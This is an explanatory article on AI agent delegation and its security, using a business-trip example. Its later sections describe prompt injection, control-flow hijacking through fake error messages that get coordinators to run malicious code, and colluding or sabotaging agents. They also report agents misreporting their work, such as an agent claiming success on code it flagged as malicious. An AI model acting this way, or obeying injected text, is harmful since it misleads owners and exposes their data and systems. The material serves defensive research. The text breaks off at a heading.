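# One-to-many delegation between AI agents: how one coordinator directs many receivers, and how such sessions are attacked and secured

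## What is one-to-many delegation, and who might attack it?

In one-to-many delegation, one AI agent splits a task into parts, hands them to several other agents and combines their answers. The first agent is the coordinator, which many papers call the orchestrator. The others are receivers, also commonly called subagents or workers. Companies already use this arrangement to write software and search scientific databases, and it suits any job that needs the services of several businesses at once. It raises security problems that a conversation between two agents does not, mainly because the receivers usually cannot see one another and learn about the rest of the job only from the coordinator.

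*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that observes and acts on an environment, often to reach a goal. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri et al., 2025), a design for governing agents that belong to different people, adds that a large language model makes the agent's decisions and that the agent acts under a particular user's authority. That user, a person or an organisation, is the agent's owner.

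A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model reads the current situation and writes what to do next, and the software does it and adds the result to the text the model reads. Each action the software takes this way is a tool call. For example, the model might write the name of a flight-search function with a date and two airports, and the software runs the function and returns the list of flights. An agent also uses a tool call to send a message to another agent.

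Because an agent works in a loop, a manipulated input can have further effects than in a plain chatbot, where it usually just produces a bad answer. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how these effects can spread. The input alters a decision, which alters the agent's memory or triggers a tool. The tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later reads that change as fact.

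### A business trip

Suppose a consultant in Toronto has to attend a two-day client meeting in Lisbon and wants to spend at most 2,500 dollars. The consultant is the owner and gives the task to a coordinator. The coordinator works with three receivers: a flight agent run by a travel agency, a hotel agent run by a booking company, and the consultant's own calendar agent. It asks the calendar agent which days are free, sends suitable dates to the flight agent, sends the arrival time to the hotel agent, and has the calendar agent enter the bookings.

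The exchange between the coordinator and one receiver is a pairwise session. The three pairwise sessions together form a one-to-many session because they serve one task. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for enforcing owners' limits on such exchanges, calls these two kinds of session A-sessions and C-sessions, respectively. It counts traffic in task messages, each of which combines an intent, the data, the context and the sender's identity.

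| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The owner's request, the total budget and all three exchanges | What goes on inside the receivers |
| Flight agent | Dates, airports, passport details, a fare limit | The hotel, the diary, the total budget |
| Hotel agent | City, nights, arrival time, payment details | The fare, the diary, the total budget |
| Calendar agent | The diary and the entries it has to make | Prices and payment details |

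Only the coordinator can add up the trip's total cost. The flight agent cannot tell whether the hotel agent received the same dates, or whether a hotel agent exists at all. The consultant knows little more, because an owner who delegates a task normally reads the finished itinerary but not the messages behind it.

Some products separate receivers less. In the version of Projects that the AI company Anthropic launched for its programming tool Claude Code in September 2026, a coordinator hands work to parallel threads. 鲍 reported in *Claude Code推出Projects* that each thread runs as a separate cloud session on its own copy of the code, but all of them draw on one shared memory. Shared memory lets one thread use what another has found, but it presumably also lets a false entry reach every thread.

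### How large these systems have become

The trip needs three receivers, but current systems can have hundreds, and the coordinator often creates them during the task. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct such groups, covers systems in which a single coordinator starts subagents as it works, gives each its own role, model, tools and local context, and runs them in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train these systems, cites the Chinese company Moonshot's figures of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its model Kimi K2.5, and 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. The K2.6 figures deserve a little less weight because they come from a company blog and product material, while the K2.5 figures come from a technical report.

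Anthropic went further, using 949 agent sessions running its Claude Mythos 5 model to search DNA databases. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The company's biologists wrote one brief, asking the agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) among 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. The search then ran for 21.5 hours without human input and produced 19 reports for people to review. It illustrates the scale of delegation better than the one-to-many structure, because Constantin's account has no single coordinator directing all the sessions. Instead, one agent planned and ran each task, a second agent reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went.

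The discovery that made the news came from a side investigation. An agent reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats and searched the literature before filing its report. This complicates security a little, because a rule that held every agent strictly to its assigned steps might have prevented the discovery.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that delegates to parallel subagents, on tasks that require building a whole program from a specification. On randomly drawn tasks, the subagents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. So for ordinary programming, an owner can often use a single agent to avoid the risks of delegation and lose little quality. The consultant has less choice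 if the booking company accepts orders only through its own agent.

### Receivers with one owner and receivers run by strangers

Reid and colleagues study what they call a governed environment, where one organisation controls the configuration and deployment of every agent. In their example, a company's personnel agent processes a new employee and has to coordinate with agents that set up computer access and payroll. The organisation can choose the model behind each receiver, write its instructions, read its logs and switch it off. After the DNA search described in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues could establish from the session transcripts how Claude had recognised the pattern.

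The consultant can do all of this with the calendar agent but none of it with the hotel agent, because the booking company chose that agent's model and instructions and keeps its logs. The consultant can still ask for evidence of who runs the hotel agent and for limits on what it may receive and do. Syros et al. and Avizheh et al. both rely on a registry for this purpose, a service that records agents and their owners and helps decide who may contact whom. Owners sign their agents' details when they register them, which ties each agent to an accountable owner. Both groups assume that whoever runs the registry follows the rules but may try to learn from the traffic they observe.

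Most large deployments so far have one owner, but agents from different companies are starting to interact. Moonshot has previewed Claw Groups, a feature for coordination across vendors, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a common way to find and message each other. Avizheh and colleagues object that Agent2Agent has no way to enforce an owner's policies on those messages.

### Prompt injection, signatures and hash functions

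Prompt injection is the placing of text in material a model will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks where the instructions end. For example, a hotel's web page could contain an instruction for AI systems to book the most expensive suite, written in white on a white background. A person wouldn't notice it, but an agent reading the page's text might act on it. Baek and colleagues list websites, documents, stored memories, tools and other agents as possible carriers. Other agents matter most for delegation, because the coordinator reads text from every receiver that answers it.

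A digital signature is evidence of who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. A signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a private key, which the sender keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing uses the private key and a message to produce a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and accepts or rejects. The usual security requirement is that an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. If the coordinator signs its booking order, the hotel agent can later show a third party that the order came from the holder of the coordinator's key. This doesn't prove that the consultant wanted the booking, because an agent compromised by a prompt injection still signs with its genuine key and produces a valid signature.

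A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, a kind of fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and a change of one character gives a completely different one. Cryptographers ask for up to three properties, depending on the use:

- Preimage resistance: given an output, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
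- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same output.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two inputs that share an output.

Collisions are dangerous because signature schemes commonly sign the hash of a message rather than the message itself. An attacker who had two booking orders with the same hash could get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other.

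Hash functions should also resist attacks by quantum computers much better than the public-key methods in common use, so Avizheh and colleagues rely on them heavily. A large quantum computer would break those public-key methods, including the ones in *SAGA*, and draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST would retire them by 2035.

### The attackers

The most familiar attacker is an outsider on the network, such as someone who controls a router between the coordinator and the hotel agent. Avizheh and colleagues assume this attacker can eavesdrop on, intercept, replay, delay or drop messages, and inject new ones. TLS, which encrypts ordinary web traffic, stops the outsider from reading the booking or altering it unnoticed, but the outsider can still delay or drop it. TLS also doesn't protect against an agent at one end of the encrypted connection, which is where all the remaining attackers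 operate.

An attacker can plant a poisoned document or web page without access to the network or an agent of their own. For example, an invitation with a hidden instruction, sent to the consultant's diary, may be enough to mislead the calendar agent. Syros and colleagues include this case in their list of threats, where an attacker compromises a legitimate, registered agent through a website or a tool. The agent keeps its valid identity and keys, so identity checks don't detect the attack. Common ownership also offers little protection, because the consultant's own agent reads text that strangers wrote.

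A receiver may also have a hostile owner from the start. For example, someone may set up a discount hotel agent and register it under their own name, with valid signatures and a valid registration. Syros and colleagues add that such an owner may persuade people to put the agent on their list of permitted contacts. Registration helps to identify the culprit afterwards, and a victim agent's owner can block the hotel agent once the abuse is discovered, but by then it may already have the payment details.

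An attacker who takes over the coordinator gets much more. In the model of Avizheh and colleagues, corrupting an agent gives the attacker its secret keys and internal state. For the coordinator, that includes the passport details, the payment details and whatever the calendar agent has sent from the diary. The attacker can also issue orders with the coordinator's genuine signature, and the receivers have no second source to check them against.

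Finally, several corrupted agents may act together. Avizheh and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a single adversary directs all corrupted agents, lets them share keys and memory, and runs copies of them on other machines. If one attacker controls both the flight agent and the hotel agent, that attacker gets both passport and payment details, and the separation in the table above no longer holds. Syros and colleagues also consider a Sybil attack, in which an attacker creates agents under many identities. Three hotel agents that recommend the same hotel could then all be controlled by one person. Their defence relies on an outside identity service to confirm that a human being is behind each account, which is a fairly strong assumption.

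The formal model by Avizheh and colleagues assumes that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before those agents start talking to others. A poisoned web page that the hotel agent opens halfway through the task corrupts it later than that, and a proof against an attacker who chooses in advance does not automatically cover one who chooses along the way. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents and published their code or data, and found that most of the evidence concerns prompts, memory and tools in single agents. They caution that this may not hold for research outside their selection. Still, their finding suggests that we can be more confident about the poisoned web page than about groups of colluding agents.

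### Attack and ordinary error

Agents also make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. The hotel agent may read 03/04 as 3 April when the coordinator meant 4 March, so the consultant arrives in Lisbon without a room. A corrupted agent, by contrast, departs from its owner's instructions because an attacker controls it or has misled it. The coordinator may be unable to tell which has happened, because it has only a confirmation with the wrong date.

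Reid and colleagues focus on error. In July 2025 they judged that most risks to organisations came from unreliable models, and that strategic deception was a smaller concern for the time being. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. Agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same material, and they can persuade each other to accept a wrong answer that none of them then challenges.

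Whether an agent is hostile or merely faulty matters for some defences and hardly at all for others. A spending limit of 2,500 dollars caps the loss whether the hotel agent is hostile or confused. The proofs in *MAGIQ* also hold in both cases, because they assume that a corrupted agent may behave in any way, including as a faulty one would. The cause matters more when a second agent is asked to check the date. This catches a mistake that the second agent would not have made, but it fails if both agents run on a model that misreads dates the same way or if both belong to the same attacker.

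## How does a coordinator divide a task and combine the answers?

A coordinator plans the parts of the task, chooses a receiver for each part, writes the subtasks and decides what background to pass on. It then starts the receivers in sequence or in parallel, collects their answers, settles any conflicts between them and reports to the owner. In most current systems a language model does all of this, so the steps can merge, and the coordinator may repeat some of them before it reports.

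### The cycle on the business trip

Suppose the client in Lisbon can meet on any two consecutive weekdays in the first half of March 2027. The coordinator first works out which subtasks depend on others. It needs dates before it can ask for flights, and an arrival time before it can ask for a room. It therefore delegates to the calendar agent, the flight agent and the hotel agent in that order, then gives the calendar agent another subtask.

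Choosing receivers takes no effort here because the consultant has one agent for each service. Writing the subtasks takes more, because a receiver has little to go on except the text it gets:

| Receiver | Text of the subtask |
|---|---|
| Calendar agent | Find five free days in a row between 1 and 14 March 2027. Return the dates only. |
| Flight agent | Find return flights from Toronto to Lisbon for one adult, leaving on 2 March 2027 and coming back on 6 March. The fare limit is 1,700 dollars. Give the fare and the local arrival time of each option. Do not book yet. |
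| Hotel agent | Find a room in Lisbon for one guest for three nights, from 3 to 6 March 2027. The guest lands at 22:40 on 3 March. Give the total price. Do not book yet. |
| Calendar agent | Enter these flights and this hotel stay. Do not change any other entry. |

The coordinator also decides what to leave out. None of these texts includes the client's name or the total budget, and the flight agent gets the passport details only when the coordinator books. The hotel agent could find a better-placed hotel if it knew where the meeting was, but then the booking company would also learn the meeting's location.

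Software settings can make this choice less deliberate. Genkit's *Multi-agent delegation*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, describes a setting that controls how many recent conversation messages a receiver gets with its subtask, and uses four in its example. If one of the four is the consultant's original request, the hotel agent learns the total budget. Receivers can also miss useful context. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an engineer's account of working with coding agents, reports that subagents did not get the guidance loaded in the main session unless the coordinator passed it on.

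The format of a message affects how much text the models must process. In *LDP*, Prakash (2026) compared plain prose with structured messages that have separate fields for the type of task, the instruction and the expected form of the answer. Structured messages used 37% fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), with no observed loss of quality. The test used 20 tasks per format and small models on one computer, so the exact reduction may not carry over to larger systems.

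The flight agent offers one flight for 1,450 dollars that lands at 22:40 and another for 1,620 dollars that lands at 10:40. The coordinator picks the cheaper one and asks the hotel agent for rooms. The cheapest room with a reception open that late costs 1,100 dollars, which brings the trip to 2,550 dollars, 50 over the budget. The coordinator asks again with the morning arrival and gets a room for 780 dollars, which lowers the total to 2,400. Neither receiver could have noticed that the cheaper flight made the whole trip more expensive.

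Reconciling answers is harder when receivers disagree about facts. The coordinator can take a vote or give more weight to the receiver that seems surer of its answer. Prakash tested confidence scores on 15 tasks that required combining three models' opinions. Using unreliable scores made the combined answer worse than using none, so a coordinator should probably ignore confidence scores it can't check.

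Finally, the coordinator books the flight and the room, has the calendar agent enter them, and sends the consultant an itinerary. The coordinator may or may not mention that it turned down a cheaper flight.

### Static and dynamic plans

The second request to the hotel agent was not in the original plan. A static plan fixes the receivers and their order before the first message, so a coordinator following one would have stopped at 2,550 dollars and reported that the trip was over budget. With a dynamic plan, the coordinator chooses the next step after reading each answer. Developers can write some exceptions into a static plan, such as trying the next flight if the total is too high, but only for problems they foresee.

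Genkit's coordinators plan dynamically, since the model can decide after each result whether to delegate again. A developer can cap the number of delegations in a single coordinator turn, and the example allows five, but a long conversation can include many more.

Dynamic planning creates a security risk because text in one receiver's answer can influence which agent the coordinator contacts next and what it sends there. A static plan prevents the answer from influencing which agent comes next, but the answer can still influence what the coordinator sends. For example, the flight agent's answer still supplies the arrival time that goes to the hotel agent.

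### Contract Net: announcement, bid and award

The idea of one agent handing out work to several others is much older than language models. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), the receivers compete for the work. The main example is a network of sensors and processors that together map vehicle traffic over a large area. A node with a task to hand out acts as the task's manager, and a node that carries it out acts as the contractor. These roles aren't permanent, so a contractor can split its task further and manage the parts.

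The manager first announces the task with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and, once idle, bid on one. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and can do so before the deadline if a bid is good enough. In Smith's example, node 25 needs signal data from its area. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract that names two of them.

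Bidding lets both sides choose by their own criteria, which may differ. A sensor node ranks nearby managers higher because communication is more reliable over short distances, while a manager selects sensors spread across its whole area.

FIPA (2002), a standards body for software agents, adopted the protocol with small changes and called the roles initiator and participant. The initiator sends *m* calls for proposals and gets *n* responses, of which *j* are proposals and *n − j* are refusals. It can accept one proposal, several or none, and an accepted proposal commits the participant to do the task. For example, a coordinator might call four hotel agents (*m* = 4) and get three responses (*n* = 3), two of them proposals (*j* = 2) and one a refusal. The call includes a deadline, so the agent that never replies doesn't hold up the trip.

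In *Enabling Agents to Dynamically Select Protocols for Interactions*, Quenum and Aknine classify Contract Net as a protocol with two roles, in which several agents play the participant role. A contest among four hotel agents fits this description, but the trip as a whole does not, because the flight, hotel and calendar agents do different jobs.

### Choosing receivers from descriptions

Many of today's coordinators assign tasks without bidding. In Genkit, a developer gives each receiver a name and a short description, such as "Writes and explains code". The software turns each receiver into a tool that the coordinator's model can call, much like a flight-search function, and the model reads the descriptions to choose one. Smith allowed for something similar with the directed contract, which a manager awards without an announcement when it already knows the right node. The chosen node could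 still refuse and give a reason.

The main difference is who judges whether a receiver is suitable. In Contract Net, each node compares the task's conditions with its own equipment and bids only when it has time. A coordinator that works from descriptions makes the judgment itself, using text somebody wrote in advance. The text doesn't show whether the receiver is busy, and a dishonest owner can exaggerate it. Smith had less reason to worry about false bids, because all the nodes were cooperating on the same problem.

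More detailed descriptions may not help much. Prakash had a coordinator choose among three models, using either skill names alone or additional data about each model's quality, cost and way of reasoning. Another model scored the answers to 30 tasks, and the average was 7.43 out of 10 with skill names, 6.80 with the additional data and 6.95 with a random choice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this was a weak test because a random choice among three receivers finds the best one a third of the time. The additional data did clearly help the coordinator send easy tasks to a suitable small model, which cut the waiting time on those tasks about twelvefold.

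### How A2A tasks work

In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, the coordinator acts as the client. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the receiver the server or remote agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the version that the project froze in March 2026.

An exchange begins when the client fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills, its network addresses and how to log in. The client then sends a message, and the remote agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier and status. A task starts as submitted and moves to working. It may pause because the agent needs more information or a login, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

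By default, the client's call waits until the task pauses or ends. This suits a question that takes five seconds, but a coordinator usually has to change the setting to have the flight and calendar agents work at the same time. It can then check the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or have the remote agent send updates to a web address.

A finished task can't restart. When the coordinator asks the hotel agent again with the morning arrival, the hotel agent opens a new task, and a shared context identifier links it to the old one. According to the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, the remote agent creates this identifier when it answers the client's first message. Prakash describes A2A as stateless and found that persistent sessions removed a 39% token overhead over ten rounds. That result concerns resending the whole history each time, which the context identifier can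 make unnecessary. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, also found that every agent-to-agent protocol in their sample keeps session state.

A context covers only one client and one remote agent. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, a software vendor's guide, explains that each agent handling requests in its networks creates its own identifiers, which apply to a conversation between two agents. The trip therefore has three contexts, and the coordinator has to keep its own record that they belong together because their identifiers don't show it. In FIPA, by contrast, the initiator creates the conversation identifier and may use the same one for all participants.

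*Life of a Task* describes a client that books a flight to Helsinki, then a hotel and a snowmobile tour that depend on the flight, and finally a spa visit that depends on the hotel. All four tasks share one context, so a single remote agent handles them and can look up the arrival time itself. If separate companies handle the flight and the hotel, the coordinator has to copy the arrival time from one exchange into the other. Using several receivers also makes it harder for a coordinator to recover if it loses its records. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, explains that version 1.0 lets a client list its tasks at a remote agent by context. The coordinator would have to identify the receivers it had used and then ask each one separately.

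### Measured gains and costs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether several agents do better than one with the same resources. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements of agents and six sets of tasks. This gave 260 combinations rather than 270, because one model was no longer available for two of the sets. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. The table compares a single agent with a coordinator whose receivers can't talk to one another.

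| Tasks | Success of a single agent | Relative change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% |

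In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Overall, the coordinator averaged 46.3%, about the same as the single agent's 46.6%, but needed 27.7 turns of reasoning instead of 7.2. The small change in software repair means little, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They report that this rule held for 94% of the pairings of model and task set in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The rule is only a rough guide, because the statistical term behind the threshold is no longer significant after they correct for testing many terms at once. The coordinator also brought no real gain in web research or command-line work, even though the single agent scored below 45% on both. If the rule holds, better models weaken the case for delegation,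 because a single agent will pass 45% on more kinds of task.

The equal budgets also matter, since every message between agents used resources that a single agent could have used for the task. An owner may be willing to pay more for a slightly better result, as in Zhang's programming tests.

A coordinator catches some mistakes. In tests by Kim and colleagues, failures to use already established information occurred at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. Misunderstandings and other coordination failures added 1.8%. Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors are amplified 4.4 times with a coordinator and 17.2 times when software simply joins the answers of independent agents. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on tokens in the transcripts. Measured by the share of tasks that fail, the amplification is only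 about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

Larger groups use more turns and tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns *T* to the number of agents *n* and got *T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, which would mean about 157 turns for ten agents. The fit includes arrangements in which all the agents talk to one another, so it may overstate the growth for a coordinator, which needs only *r* × *n* exchanges to consult *n* receivers in *r* rounds. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that building applications took the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. But the owner pays for the total, which kept rising as agents joined. Kim and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic that agents use 15 times more tokens, though they don't give the baseline.

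### Tasks that divide well

The transcripts collected by Kim and colleagues help explain the two extremes in the table. In financial analysis, one receiver read news about regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the coordinator could combine their findings at the end. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. The coordinator gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three receivers, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Both cases fit Smith's 1980 advice that a task should split into fairly large, independent parts, or the effort of distributing them outweighs the gain in speed.

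If the receivers take times *t*₁ to *tₙ*, they need the sum of these times in sequence but only the longest of them in parallel. Working in parallel saves time overall only if this difference exceeds the time the coordinator takes to write subtasks and reconcile answers. Garg ran four subagents on a program, and the three with known times took about 12, 5.5 and 7 minutes. In parallel, these three needed about 12 minutes instead of 24.5, so they saved time overall if coordination took less than about 12.5 minutes.

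Garg's session also had overhead that this sum doesn't include. Two subagents worked on the same part of the program, and each had to learn the same surrounding code. While checking on a running subagent, the coordinator twice copied the subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into its own context. The model then had to process this text again at every later step. The coordinator ranked this as the most wasteful mistake of the session, but Garg had no token counts to confirm it.

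The search for the trip is easy to divide because several travel agencies and hotel agents can look for offers at the same time. Combining the offers is harder. With three flights and ten rooms, the coordinator could read 13 offers and take the cheapest of each kind if the two choices were independent. But the choice of room depends on the arrival time, so the coordinator may have to compare 30 combinations, some of which require asking a hotel agent another question.

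## What can a corrupted receiver do to the coordinator and the other receivers?

A corrupted receiver does most of its damage through the text it returns. The coordinator reads that text, treats parts of it as fact or instruction, and writes new subtasks on its own authority. The other receivers accept these subtasks because they come from the coordinator. A corrupted hotel agent can therefore affect the flight and calendar agents without exchanging a message with them. A corrupted receiver can return false results, redirect the coordinator's work, or obtain data that only another receiver holds. It may also have been given the work because of a false identity or a false claim about its abilities.

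### How harm passes through the coordinator

Suppose the hotel agent quotes a room price and says the hotel can confirm the room only after it learns the guest's other appointments in Lisbon. The coordinator's model receives the price and the condition as one piece of text. If it accepts the condition, it asks the calendar agent for the appointments and forwards them to the hotel agent. The calendar agent has little reason to refuse, because the request does come from the consultant's coordinator.

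Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Someone without the program's legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority for them. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that an honest receiver can become a confused deputy too. When the receiver reads a malicious web page and reports what it found, the attacker's request reaches the coordinator as the output of a trusted agent.

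Keeping receivers apart gives them only limited protection, because a corrupted receiver can still reach the others through the coordinator. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a receiver that knows nothing about the others has less scope to harm them. But the hotel agent doesn't need to know that a calendar agent exists. It only has to describe a task, and the coordinator, which knows every receiver, picks the one that can do it. If the coordinator copies an injected instruction into its next subtask, the instruction may also take over the agent that reads it.

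Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often such attacks work. They built a system for analysing financial documents, with a coordinator and five receivers, and attacked it in 14 ways with 50 prepared texts each. An attack succeeded if the targeted agent did something outside its permitted scope. Seven of the 14 attacks travel between agents or exploit the way the coordinator directs them:

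| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions inside one agent's answer to another | 36% |
| An answer formatted to look like a system message | 34% |
| Answers so long that they push out the reader's original instructions | 28% |
| Requests that draw in agents outside the planned path | 26% |
| Making the coordinator send tasks to the wrong agent | 32% |
| Corrupting the coordinator's combined result | 28% |
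| Preventing the coordinator from stopping | 24% |

Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest of the three rates, so a typical system of that generation would probably have resisted the attacks somewhat better. These models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

A coordinator can also stop some attacks. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran 300 attack cases against teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, using ten models. Instructions planted in outside material succeeded in 27.4% of cases on average when a central coordinator assigned the work, and in 56.4% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. Kavathekar and colleagues still warn that the coordinator is a single point of failure.

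### False results

The hotel agent can confirm a room that doesn't exist, or quote a price that rises after booking. In one attack that Kavathekar and colleagues tested, a single agent had instructions to give wrong or nonsensical answers and to sabotage its tools. Under a central coordinator, the attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and averaged about 44%. The two arrangements without a coordinator averaged about 47%, so the coordinator hardly helped. This may be because a false result need not contain anything that looks like an instruction.

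Pairs of colluding agents succeeded less often, in only 2% to 12% of cases under a coordinator. In several cases, the score was lower because only one of the two agents carried out its malicious task, so the low rates don't mean that collusion is a minor threat.

Coordinators also accept unchecked results when nobody is attacking them. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined 147 recorded runs from two ordinary benchmarks, one of which used a single agent. They found that in 78 runs the system had accepted an answer without cross-checking it. In one of these runs, the coordinator planned four searches but did none of them. It gave its final answer at the second step and wrote that it knew the answer from the literature.

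These are weaknesses an attacker might exploit, not successful attacks. The distinction matters most for the category that Bappy and colleagues call prompt injection, which they found in 102 of the 147 runs. In their example, an agent cited a search it had made up, but nobody had planted an instruction to make it do so.

Bappy and colleagues then staged real attacks on a separate system of ten agents, using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. False signals that the work was complete succeeded in 81% to 86% of runs, poisoned plans and review verdicts in 79% to 83%, and substituted agents in 76% to 78%. Planted instructions succeeded least often, in 61% to 72% of runs, although Bappy and colleagues call them the most effective attack. The system recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks, even though it included a reviewer, a critic and a validator. Several of these attacks counted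 as successful if other agents only accepted or forwarded the false content, so the rates aren't comparable with those for stolen data or executed code.

Simple checks can catch a hotel agent that reports a price of minus 40 dollars, but not one that reports a plausible false price. The coordinator can only detect that by checking another source, such as a second hotel agent that doesn't share the first one's owner or errors.

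### Redirected work

The order in which a coordinator calls its receivers is the system's control flow. In what Triedman and colleagues call control-flow hijacking, an attacker changes this order and may reach a receiver that the owner never meant to involve. Receivers return the content that the coordinator asked for, along with reports on the work, such as progress updates and error messages. The coordinator uses these reports to choose its next step, so the attacker imitates a report to change that step.

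In the basic version, an attacker writes a fake error message in a file, claiming that the file opens only when run as a program. When a user asks for the file's contents, the file-reading agent returns this message. The coordinator treats it as an obstacle and has a code-running agent run the file, which gives the attacker control of the user's computer. The same readiness to work around obstacles is useful in ordinary tasks, and is why the coordinator asked for another room when the trip came to 2,550 dollars.

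Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source toolkits, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. For each pairing of a model with a way of coordinating agents, they combined two wordings of the user's request with three fake error messages and ran each combination ten times. When the attack came from a web page, the system ran malicious code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged over models, with rates for individual models ranging from 2% to 100%. Simple averages of the individual models' rates come to roughly 49% to 77%, so the published averages may be a little low.

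Older prompt injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on the same systems. A model's refusal of harmful requests didn't protect the systems built on it. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked directly, but systems built on it did so in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but still reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered it to run the code.

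#### Separating planning from untrusted text

One defence is a static plan, written by a planner that reads only the owner's request. The hotel agent's question about appointments would then never reach the calendar agent. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) objects that such designs assume the owner's request alone determines the right actions. An agent that deals with outside agents has to respond to what they offer, as the coordinator did when it asked for rooms a second time. The objection is about what a fixed plan can do, and doesn't establish how often the lost flexibility would matter.

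A plan that fixes the order of the calls would also have to fix what each receiver may do when its turn comes. One of the AutoGen arrangements that Triedman and colleagues tested calls the agents in a set order, and the web attack still succeeded in 58% of attempts, presumably because the code-running agent still got its turn.

#### Fixed result formats

Abdelnabi and colleagues restrict the language of the answers instead. A separate model converts each message from an outside agent into a fixed set of fields, such as room type, star rating and price per night. An ordinary program then checks every field and rejects, for example, a room type that isn't on the list or a price that isn't a number. Hotel names can't come from a list, so the program replaces each one with a numbered label, and the coordinator never reads any instruction a name contains. An injection may still manipulate the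 converting model, but the program checks that model's output.

They tested this on travel planning and other tasks, against a hostile outside agent that could adapt its messages over several turns. When all agents used GPT-5, attempts to manipulate the user's agent succeeded 55.3% of the time without protection and 1.1% with the fixed format. The average quality rating of the travel plans rose from 7.7 to 8.3. The plans covered 94.5% of the required subgoals, down from 95.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

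Much of the work comes beforehand, because every line of business needs its own format. A model derived the formats for travel, property and insurance from records of ordinary conversations, and each had between 112 and 217 fields. A model also has to convert each incoming message into the format. The coordinator loses any information that has no field. If the format doesn't include reception hours, for example, the coordinator can't learn that a guest who lands at 22:40 will find the hotel locked.

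#### Filtering at boundaries

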